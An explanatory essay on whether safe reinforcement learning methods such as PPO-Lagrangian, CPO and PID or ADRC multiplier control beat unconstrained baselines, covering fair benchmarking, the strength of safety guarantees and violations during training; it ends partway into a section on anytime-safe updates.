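# Do Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Outperform Their Unconstrained Baselines Under Rigorous Evaluation?

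## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison fair?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm within bounds. Most safe methods extend an ordinary learning algorithm, so the natural baseline for each is the same algorithm without the extension. Whether the extension is an improvement depends on the criteria used, which differ between papers.

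*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from the AI company OpenAI. Its Goal task is a standard test and serves as an example here. A robot drives across a flat arena towards a marked circle, which the simulator moves elsewhere each time the robot reaches it. Scattered over the floor are hazards, circular patches that the robot can drive through but should avoid. One run of the task, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps. The layout changes at random between episodes, so memorising a route does not help.

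At each step the robot's sensors describe its surroundings (the state), and the robot chooses an action, in the simplest case how much to turn and how hard to push forwards or backwards. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, and the total over an episode is the return. Separately from the reward, the simulator records a cost of 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for every other step. A cost of 60 means 60 unsafe steps out of 1,000, whether the robot made one long crossing of a hazard or thirty short ones. The cost limit, written d, is the largest expected cost per episode that the designer will accept. Ray and colleagues chose d = 25, or 2.5 per cent of the steps, and many later studies kept that number, although nothing in the task itself makes 25 the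 boundary of safety.

### The formal problem

Researchers write this task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is the ordinary formal model of reinforcement learning plus a cost and a limit on it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a recent benchmark of simulated robot tasks, give it as the tuple (S, A, P, r, c, d, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The functions r and c assign a reward and a cost to each step, d is the cost limit, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. The agent has to find the policy π that solves

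$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and 𝔼_π is the average over the episodes the policy π might produce. J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected cost.

The formula limits the average cost over episodes, so a policy with zero cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers both this popular constraint and stricter ones, such as a limit that must hold at every step.

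Interpreting a cost limit also requires knowing whether it applies to the discounted or undiscounted sum of costs. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 even if every step is unsafe. If unsafe steps fall evenly over a 1,000-step episode, a discounted limit of 25 allows about 250 of them, ten times as many as an undiscounted limit of 25. Ray and colleagues constrain the undiscounted sum. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with discounting but evaluate the trained policies on the undiscounted sum.

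The penalised baseline is an ordinary algorithm trained without a constraint, on a reward from which a fixed multiple of the cost is subtracted. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write this reward, for a single cost, as r − λc, where λ is the weight on the cost. Ray and colleagues object that the right λ for a desired safety level can't be known before training, and that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost don't make the system meaningfully safer. A constraint can express that point, but a fixed penalty still lowers the reward for any cost below it.

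### The baselines and their extensions

Most of the unconstrained baselines use one of three ordinary algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) works similarly, but explicitly limits the distance between the two policies instead of clipping. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored experience, which it reuses many times, and adds a bonus for randomness in its actions to keep the agent exploring.

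PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a penalty whose size changes during training. The policy update maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), and λ, now called the Lagrange multiplier, follows a rule of its own, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives as

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where k counts the updates and η is a step size. Suppose the robot's average cost is 60 and the limit is 25. With η = 0.035, one update raises λ by 0.035 × 35, or about 1.2. The price of cost goes on rising until the average cost drops below 25, and then it starts to fall.

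The same method turns SAC into SAC-Lagrangian. *SGPC* (2026) describes the general version for algorithms of this type. The program trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, and adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) extends TRPO by solving, at each update, for the step that most improves the return while staying within the trust region and keeping the estimated cost within the limit. Ray and colleagues describe it as a form of TRPO that recalculates its penalty coefficient at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next.

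A fair comparison pairs a safe method with the unconstrained version of the same algorithm. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that setting λ, the weight on cost, to zero would give standard PPO. PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty and PPO-Lagrangian are then the same algorithm with λ set to zero, to a constant that a person picks, or by a rule that responds to the measured cost. Differences in their results can therefore be attributed to how they handle cost. Comparing SAC-Lagrangian with plain PPO changes both the learning algorithm and the treatment of cost, so no one can tell which produced the difference.

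### Three questions, three rankings

The claim that a safe method "outperforms" its baseline can refer to any of three things, which papers often conflate: whether the constrained method violates constraints less than the unconstrained baseline, how much return it gives up, and whether it beats a penalised baseline, which also uses the cost signal.

Tomilin and colleagues compare unconstrained PPO with CRPO, a constrained method, in one episode of their own Goal task. CRPO maximizes reward while its estimated cost is under the limit and reduces cost otherwise. PPO cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and reached 31. These two trajectories do not show whether PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty would have found the same route as CRPO.

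An invented example with a cost limit of 25 makes the point in numbers.

| Method | Return | Cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 30 | 60 | No |
| Constrained method | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Penalised baseline | 22 | 23 | Yes |

The constrained method does much better on violations than the unconstrained baseline, cutting the cost from 60 to 24 and meeting a limit that the baseline exceeds by 35. But its return is 10 points lower, a drop of one third, which puts it last of the three on return. The penalised baseline has both a higher return and a lower cost. A paper that reported only the top two rows could truthfully claim a 60 per cent reduction in cost, but a reader who also saw the bottom row would ask what the constraint machinery had contributed.

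There are two reasons to be careful before declaring the penalised baseline the winner. First, the margins are narrow. On a Safety Gym-style Goal task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues found standard deviations of about 0.6 to 2 in both return and cost across ten runs, so gaps of 2 and 1 could be due to chance if they came from only a few runs. Second, the table omits how the experimenter found the penalty. Spoor and colleagues trained with 25 values of λ per task to map out the trade-off. If the penalised baseline needed such a search and the constrained method reached a cost of 24 at the first attempt, the constrained method has the advantage of requiring much less work and, on a physical robot, causing many fewer collisions, though this is separate from having a better final policy.

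The choice of limit also matters. If the designer had accepted a cost of 60, the unconstrained baseline would have met the limit with the highest return, and there would have been no reason to train anything else.

### The unconstrained baseline as a yardstick

PPO without a cost term learns to avoid a hazard only if the hazard slows it down. Ray and colleagues trained their unconstrained agents on a reward that contained no information about cost. If a constrained method does not commit fewer violations than such an agent, either the method is broken or the task is too easy to test it. Committing fewer violations therefore shows little more than that the cost signal influenced the policy.

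The unconstrained baseline provides a reference point for both safety and reward. Ray and colleagues included it to check that their tasks were not "trivially" safe, meaning that doing the task well did not already produce safe behaviour. The check is useful because, at the easiest level of CRAX, plain PPO stayed within the limit on two of eight tasks, and on one of them it collected more reward than any other method that stayed within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues otherwise treat PPO's score as a rough estimate of the return available when safety is ignored. The estimate is rough because PPO may fail to find the best policy.

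Ray and colleagues divide each method's return by unconstrained PPO's return, and its cost above the limit by PPO's cost above the limit. In the invented example, dividing by the unconstrained baseline's results gives the constrained method 0.67 on return and 0 on violation, and the penalised baseline 0.73 and 0. Both measures are needed because a robot that never moves would score a perfect 0 on violation if it started clear of the hazards.

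### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison is fair if all methods get the same amount of tuning and data and face the same stated cost limit, each method is run enough times, and training cost and final cost are reported separately.

Equal tuning means spending equal effort to find good settings for each algorithm, not giving them all the same settings. For fairness, *EigenSafe* (2025) used the same hyperparameter values (settings fixed before training) for all its baselines. But a value that works well for one algorithm can make another fail. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), SAC-Lagrangian needed a very low learning rate for its policy network on the Goal task. Raising it to the rate that worked on the speed-limit tasks reduced the return to about zero. Anyone who had used the higher rate on every task would have reported that SAC-Lagrangian cannot do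 the Goal task.

Constrained methods also have more settings to tune. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or learning rate for λ may leave the agent with little reward, while small ones may let it violate the constraint. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, adds that too high a learning rate makes training oscillate. Giving each method ten trials is therefore defensible but not neutral, because the constrained method has to spread its trials over more settings. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and cautioned that their results did not show the best that any class could do.

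Equal data means the same number of steps in the simulator. Ray and colleagues trained the simple robots for 10 million steps, Spoor and colleagues used 35 million, and Tomilin and colleagues used 500 million. Because the step counts differ, a PPO-Lagrangian score can be compared with a PPO score from the same study but not with one from another study.

Repeated runs matter because the random seed alone can decide whether a run succeeds. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task, while Spoor's and Tomilin's teams mostly used ten. How experimenters choose the policy to test also matters. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained every method on the same ten seeds, used ten-episode evaluations to select one saved policy per seed, and then tested that policy over another 1,000 episodes. The reported figures come from this later test, so lucky results during selection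 don't inflate them.

The cost limit should be the same for every method in the table, and one limit is seldom enough. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* set a limit of d = 25 for every baseline except RESPO, whose formulation requires zero cost. A method built for zero cost will tend to look overly conservative beside methods allowed a cost of 25. Spoor and colleagues argue that using one limit tests only one point on the Pareto frontier, the curve of policies for which no other policy has both higher return and lower cost. Tightening the limit slightly reduces return a lot where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat. For the Goal task, they recommend testing at limits of both 15 and 40.

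Final cost describes the trained policy, while training cost measures the harm done during training. Ray and colleagues measure training cost as a rate, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps, and report it alongside final return and final cost. With 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, a run whose average episode met the limit has a rate of at most 0.025. Over 10 million steps, that still allows up to 250,000 unsafe steps, which would be harmless in a simulator but not on a factory floor. The rate can distinguish two methods that both finish at a cost of 24 after very different training histories. However, Ray and colleagues concede that a run swinging between very safe and very dangerous episodes can have the same rate as a steady one.

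## What exactly do the safety guarantees promise?

Many papers on constrained methods include a safety proof, which could in principle replace some of these measurements. But the guarantees differ greatly in strength, and each depends on assumptions. The table orders them by how much harm they rule out when those assumptions hold. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit.

| Guarantee | What it still allows | Main assumptions |
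|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a feasible policy (Lagrangian methods) | Any amount of violation before convergence | Some policy is strictly within the limit; usually a finite number of states |
| Bounded violation after each update (CPO) | A cost above the limit, by up to a calculated amount, after every update | The algorithm solves each update exactly |
| Bounded total violation over learning | Violations in a shrinking share of episodes | Finite numbers of states and actions; some policy is strictly within the limit |
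| Safety with a stated probability | Failure of any size, with a probability chosen in advance | Valid statistics, and data from the environment where the policy will run |
| No violation | Nothing | A correct model of what can follow each action; a safe starting state |

The order is approximate, because a stated probability often qualifies the other promises as well.

### Convergence in the limit

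A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive, and raising λ drives the expression towards minus infinity. If a policy is within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the return. The outer maximisation therefore picks the policy with the highest return among those within the limit, as the original problem requires. Training approximates this by alternately improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ by the rule given earlier for PPO-Lagrangian, known as the dual update. The J_C in that rule is the cost of a policy that has already run, so the update does not bound the next policy's cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CPO, objects to such methods mainly because only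 the policy at convergence comes with a guarantee.

Training can also fail to converge, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot has two routes. The fast one earns a return of 30 at a cost of 50, the slow one earns 20 at no cost, and the cost limit is 25. The fast route has the higher value of J_R − λJ_C when λ is below 0.2, and the slow route does when λ is above 0.2. Suppose also that λ starts at 0.15, the step size η is 0.004, and the policy switches fully to the better route before each update of λ. The robot first takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises by 0.1 to 0.25. It then takes the slow route and lands 25 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.15 and the cycle repeats forever. Training never produces the best policy within the limit, which chooses each route with equal probability and has an average return of 25 and an average cost of 25.

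The standard theorems guarantee that the constraint holds on average over all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call this average a mixture policy and explain why almost nobody uses one. The user would have to store every policy from the run and draw one at random at deployment. Any single policy may still break the constraint badly. In the two-route example, half the draws give a cost of 50. Lu and colleagues show the same oscillation in a simulated problem with one constraint and two actions.

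Newer theorems cover the last policy, which is the one people deploy. They often add a bonus for randomness to the objective, which gives each λ a single best policy and lets training settle on something like the coin toss. Most of the earlier results that Lu and colleagues list also assume that an episode could start in any state. Lu and colleagues remove that assumption. For problems with finitely many states, the number of policy-gradient evaluations their fastest single-loop method needs grows as the target error to the power −3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. They extend the proof to log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features, but PPO-Lagrangian normally trains a deep network. A theorem about the last policy also does not limit how many violations occur earlier in training.

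### A bound after every update

CPO's guarantee applies during training. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the algorithm solves its update exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here δ is the size of the trust region, the largest average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence the algorithm allows between the old and new policies. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and then the old one.

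The proof starts from an exact identity for the difference in cost between a new policy π′ and an old policy π:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The cost advantage A_C is how much more future cost action a brings in state s than the old policy's usual behaviour would. The average runs over the states the new policy will visit, with later steps discounted. The new policy hasn't run yet, so CPO uses the states the old policy visited instead.

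Achiam and colleagues show that this substitution underestimates the cost by at most 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so inside the trust region its average is at most √(δ/2). The underestimate is therefore at most √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)². Since the update keeps the estimated cost at or below d, the true cost can exceed d by no more than this amount. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up cost over many steps, and the other comes from small changes in actions moving the robot into different states later on.

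With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the added term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140.$$

The theorem therefore caps the discounted cost at d + 140, but the cost can never exceed 100 because each step costs at most 1. The bound excludes no policy, even with a limit of zero. The chosen ε is modest. It means that in the worst state, one step under the new policy changes expected future cost by a tenth of the cost of an unsafe step. Reducing the added term to 5 with the other values unchanged would require a δ 784 times smaller, about 0.000013, and would slow learning accordingly. The bound is more useful over short horizons. At γ = 0.9, the added term is about 1.3, against a maximum cost of 10.

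Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with a stronger guarantee, which keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. It increases the estimated cost by a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. For discount factors close to 1, this penalty is large enough that the steps might be very small, so they replaced it with the trust region and accepted the weaker bound. They accordingly claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in the abstract, but elsewhere they claim constraint satisfaction throughout training, which the theorem for CPO doesn't support.

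CPO's implementation approximates even this weaker update. It treats the return and the cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that CPO's estimates match the true return and its slope at the current policy but can become less accurate further away. The implementation also estimates the slopes and the current cost from a finite sample of episodes, and solves the resulting equations only approximately. A line search then shortens any step that appears to break the constraint, but it relies on the same sampled estimates. If no step in the trust region meets the limit, CPO temporarily ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

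Achiam and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and added a safety margin: they penalized the agent for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as well as for being in one. Their training curves stayed close to the limit, but this is experimental evidence, of the kind the next section examines, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

### Total violation and the cancellation of errors

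Another branch of theory asks how much violation accumulates while an algorithm learns an unknown CMDP over K episodes. The answer depends on how one adds it up:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

The robot that alternates between the slow and the fast route has episode costs of 0 and 50 in turn. Its average cost of 25 meets the limit, but half of its episodes cost twice the limit. Over 1,000 episodes, the weak sum is zero because each safe episode cancels an unsafe one, while the strong sum is 12,500. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the existing bounds for Lagrangian methods in this setting were all of the weak kind. A more careful proof would not have fixed this,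 because the algorithms themselves oscillate.

OptAug-CMDP has a strong bound on total violation that grows roughly as √K. Because this is slower than K, the average violation per episode tends to zero. The bound also assumes that the user already has a policy strictly inside the limit and knows by how much. For example, a racing car may have a known policy that stays on the track but may be arbitrarily slow. The algorithm repeats the known policy until it has a usable model of the environment, and only then starts to explore.

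*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the algorithm know a strictly safe policy, though one must still exist. Its method is an ordinary Lagrangian scheme with a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large values of λ, and its strong bound grows as K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a √K bound over a million episodes allows at most 1,000 episodes that exceed the limit by a full unsafe step or more, while a K^0.93 bound allows about 380,000, or 38 per cent. That share would fall below 1 per cent only if K exceeded 10^28.

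The algorithm did better than its bound in a small simulation. Müller and colleagues generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, arranged so that reward and safety conflicted. They tried six settings for each algorithm, reported the best and averaged over five runs. The ordinary Lagrangian algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the oscillation but not its size. Adding the two extra terms damped the oscillation. The ordinary algorithm scored better on the weak measure but worse on the strong one. However, Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment, and the benefit took many episodes to appear with the settings from their theorem.

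*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) has the strongest result of this kind among the algorithms it compares. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a cost below the true limit, with a wide margin early on, when its estimates are poor, and a narrower one later. The margin shrinks no faster than the estimation errors, so total violation hardly grows however long training lasts. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also tightens the limit in its strict variant, and loosens it slightly in its relaxed one. FlexDOME trades reward for safety. Its bound on lost return over K episodes grows as K^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for methods whose bound grows as √K. The constants depend on the numbers of states and actions and on episode length. A continuous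 arena has infinitely many states, so none of these bounds applies to the Goal task as it stands.

### Counting every unsafe step

Even the strong sum can miss violations in individual episodes, because it uses each policy's expected cost, which lets a policy's low-cost episodes cancel out its high-cost ones. The coin-tossing policy from the two-route example meets the limit exactly in expectation, so its strong violation stays at zero even though about half its episodes have a cost of 50.

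Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, close that gap by judging each step separately. They give every state a cost c(s) and set a threshold τ, and they add up max(0, c(s) − τ) over every step the agent takes. A safe step can't pay for an unsafe one, either later in the episode or in another episode. With high probability, the total for their algorithm SUCBVI after T steps is at most of the order of

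$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2 A H^2,$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the length of an episode. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the growth of the first term in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by some fixed margin, as a hazard that costs 1 would with a threshold of 0.5, the total stops growing with T altogether.

With 1,000 states, 4 actions and episodes of 100 steps, the second term comes to 40 billion, again ignoring constants. Since a step can add at most 1 to the total, the bound excludes nothing until training has run for more than 40 billion steps, 80 times the 500 million that Tomilin and colleagues used on CRAX. The theorem shows that an algorithm can eventually learn to avoid unsafe states, but its bound is too large to be useful even for a problem this small.

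### Safety with a stated probability

The bounds of Müller's, Zuo's and Xiong's teams hold "with high probability". If a bound holds with 99 per cent probability and someone repeated the entire learning process many times, the total violation would stay under the bound in at least 99 per cent of the repetitions. This does not imply that 99 per cent of episodes are safe, and the bound does not limit the violation in the remaining 1 per cent of repetitions.

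Safe policy improvement tries to find a better policy than an existing controller, the behaviour policy, using only a fixed set of data recorded from that controller. The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, the new policy's return is not much lower than the behaviour policy's. "Safe" has a different meaning here because the guarantee concerns return, with no separate cost or cost limit.

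*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the Soft-SPIBB algorithms with a safety proof that turned out to be wrong. The algorithms let the new policy differ from the behaviour policy at any state, but by less where there are fewer data. The proof assumed that, after any action, the average uncertainty about the next state and action was less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current ones. This uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of times an action appears in the data.

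Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, refuted the assumption with a simple example. From a starting state with a single available action, the agent moves to one of n final states with equal probability. If n is 2 and the data contain 100 visits to the start, each final state has about 50 visits, so its uncertainty is about √2, or 1.41, times that of the start. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows a ratio of only 1.05. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor above about 0.71, and more final states break it for lower ones. On the random test problems from the original paper, they also found no discount factor above 0.6 at which the assumption held everywhere.

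The flaw invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the algorithms are dangerous. Scholl and colleagues repaired the theory by adding a condition: in every state, the new policy's actions must look at least as good in the data as the behaviour policy's. They then ran the algorithms 10,000 times each on two small benchmarks. Measured by the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs, a variant that never had a proof did best in the whole family, and the original version with the broken proof did slightly better than the repaired one.

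The repaired guarantee is also loose. In one benchmark with only 25 states, a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The behaviour policy scored 29.5, and Scholl and colleagues chose settings that guaranteed a score of at least 21.5. A policy that acts at random scores 20.7, so a policy could meet the guarantee while doing barely better than random. The actual results were far better, and after a million recorded steps even the worst 1 per cent of runs averaged 32.1. Under the same guarantee, an older algorithm in the same family would have needed nearly two million recorded examples of an action in a state before it could change the policy there.

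### No violation, given a correct model

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't avoid every violation, because it can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. Müller and colleagues describe this as a limit of the problem itself, which no algorithm can overcome without further assumptions.

If the agent knows which states are unsafe and which states can follow each action, it can avoid violations entirely. Xiong and colleagues calculate which states it must avoid, working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the set to avoid contains just the unsafe states. One step earlier, it also contains every state in which every available action could lead into the last step's set. Repeating this back to the first step identifies states that look harmless but from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety, such as a car that is still on the road but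 moving too fast to stop before a wall. Every state outside the set has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent outside it, so an agent that starts outside and picks only such actions will never enter an unsafe state.

The calculation needs no probabilities, only a complete list of what can happen. If the list omits skidding on ice, the calculation may count a state as safe even though a skid from there would send the car into the wall, and the proof then holds only for roads without ice. SUCBVI begins with an empty list, treats every action as safe, and adds outcomes as it observes them, so its violations during learning come from outcomes not yet on the list or costs it had underestimated. Verified action filters, covered in a later section, start from a model that an engineer supplies, so their guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

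## Do constrained methods keep the agent safe while it is still learning?

Constrained methods usually still violate the cost limit during training, but less often than the unconstrained baseline. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) counted these violations in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their HalfCheetah task, a simulated running robot must keep its average speed below half that of a fully trained PPO agent. Unconstrained PPO broke the limit in 378 of 1,000 training episodes. FOCOPS, a constrained method that first finds an improved policy within the limit and then fits the neural network to it, broke it in about 203, and PPO-Lagrangian in 108.

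These counts should be read alongside the return, because an agent can avoid violations by performing the task badly. None of the three methods broke the limit in the first 100 episodes, because the robot had not yet learned to run. In a second task, the agent drives a racing car using images as input and incurs a cost whenever a wheel skids, with a limit of zero. PPO violated the limit in 975 of 1,000 episodes, FOCOPS in 581 and PPO-Lagrangian in 101. But PPO-Lagrangian's final return was −3.2, compared with 3.9 for an agent acting at random, which suggests that it avoided skidding by barely driving.

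### Why the cost overshoots

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the violations of Lagrangian methods to the rule for updating the multiplier λ. Each update adds a multiple of J_C − d, so λ is a running total of past violations minus past slack. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot because the total is still low when a violation begins and still high when it ends.

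An invented example shows the delay. Suppose λ = 2 balances reward against cost. The expected cost rises by 10 per policy update for each unit that λ is below 2, and falls by 10 for each unit above it. The cost limit is 25, the step size η is 0.1, and λ starts at 1. Each row gives the measured cost and the λ that the program then uses for the next policy update. The last two columns show a modified rule, explained below.

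| Update | Cost, ordinary rule | λ, ordinary rule | Cost, modified rule | λ, modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| 3 | 35 | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| 7 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 2 |

Under the ordinary rule, λ is too low at first and the cost climbs to 35. The second update raises λ to 2, which only stops the climb, and the cost starts to fall after the third. By the fourth update the cost is back at the limit, but λ is still 3 because nothing has reduced the running total, so the cost keeps falling to 15. λ then shrinks back to 1, and the cycle repeats. The delay in λ is enough to keep the cost oscillating even though the policy changes gradually here, rather than jumping between extremes as it did in the earlier two-route example.

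Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated four-legged robot, where λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They explain it with a result from the 1980s about training by small continuous steps. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the negative of the return, g = J_C − d, and α the learning rate of λ. If training holds the cost exactly at the limit, the parameters obey

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

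This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. With little friction, the policy swings past the limit and back many times before it settles. The usual convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which adds to the delay.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replace the ordinary rule with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard technique in engineering:

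$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Δ is the current violation, J_C − d, and I is the running total of Δ, with the total kept from falling below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are fixed weights, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

The proportional term K_P Δ responds immediately to a violation and disappears as soon as the violation ends. The modified rule in the table adds this term with K_P = 0.1. When the cost reaches 35, λ jumps to 3 instead of 2, and when the cost returns to 25, λ drops straight to 2. The correction is exact with this example's numbers, but in real training the cost estimates are noisy and the damping is partial. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds a matrix to A that can increase but never reduce the friction. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises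 λ while the cost is climbing but still below the limit.

Stooke and colleagues measured the benefit by summing max(0, J_C − d) over training. This is the strong sum from the previous section, estimated from training episodes. They tested PPO with a range of K_I values on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging over four runs. Proportional control reduced the sum on every task for K_I below 0.1. A very large K_I also stopped the oscillation without a proportional term, but λ then swung between extremes and the return fell. Adding derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

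PID control has three weights to tune, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that good values rarely transfer between tasks. They borrow another technique from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which makes two changes. One is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than λ that is moving the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy. λ then compensates for that estimate. The other is a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost starts at J₀ and is neither rising nor falling, the target is

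$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t},$$

where c_r sets the speed. With a starting cost of 75, a limit of 25, c_r = 0.1 and time counted in updates, the target is about 62 after 10 updates and 27 after 50. ADRC therefore tolerates violations early in training in order to avoid repeated ones later. If the target is simply d throughout, the formula for λ has the same three terms as PID control, with weights that depend on how fast the observer adapts.

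On RacecarGoal, a version of the Goal task with a simulated racing car, five seeds gave these averages over the whole of training:

| Algorithm and rule for λ | Violation rate | Average excess over the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 81% | 31 | 54 |
| PPO, PID | 72% | 27 | 49 |
| PPO, ADRC | 47% | 12 | 30 |
| TRPO, ordinary | 64% | 23 | 44 |
| TRPO, PID | 49% | 12 | 31 |
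| TRPO, ADRC | 34% | 6 | 22 |

Violation rates varied widely between seeds. For PPO, the standard deviation was 25 points with PID and 22 with ADRC, about as large as the gap between the two methods' violation rates. ADRC made little difference on this task for TD3, which learns from stored experience as SAC does. TD3's violation rate was 71 per cent with ADRC and 73 per cent with PID.

According to the abstract, ADRC cuts the violation rate by up to 74 per cent, the size of violations by 89 per cent and the average cost by 67 per cent. All three figures match a single comparison on RacecarGoal, between PID and ADRC with the best of three values that Zhang and colleagues tried for one of its weights. In the table above, the corresponding reductions for PPO are about 35, 55 and 39 per cent. Across the two tasks and four algorithms in their main comparison, ADRC still had violation rates of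 29 to 71 per cent.

### Updates that stay inside the limit

Even a well-damped multiplier reacts only after the agent has incurred costs. The alternative is to restrict each policy update so that a safe policy leads to another safe one. CPO attempts this, but its theorem allows the new policy to exceed the limit. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proves a stronger result for a method called RL-SGF. "Anytime" means the user can stop training after any update and still have a safe policy.

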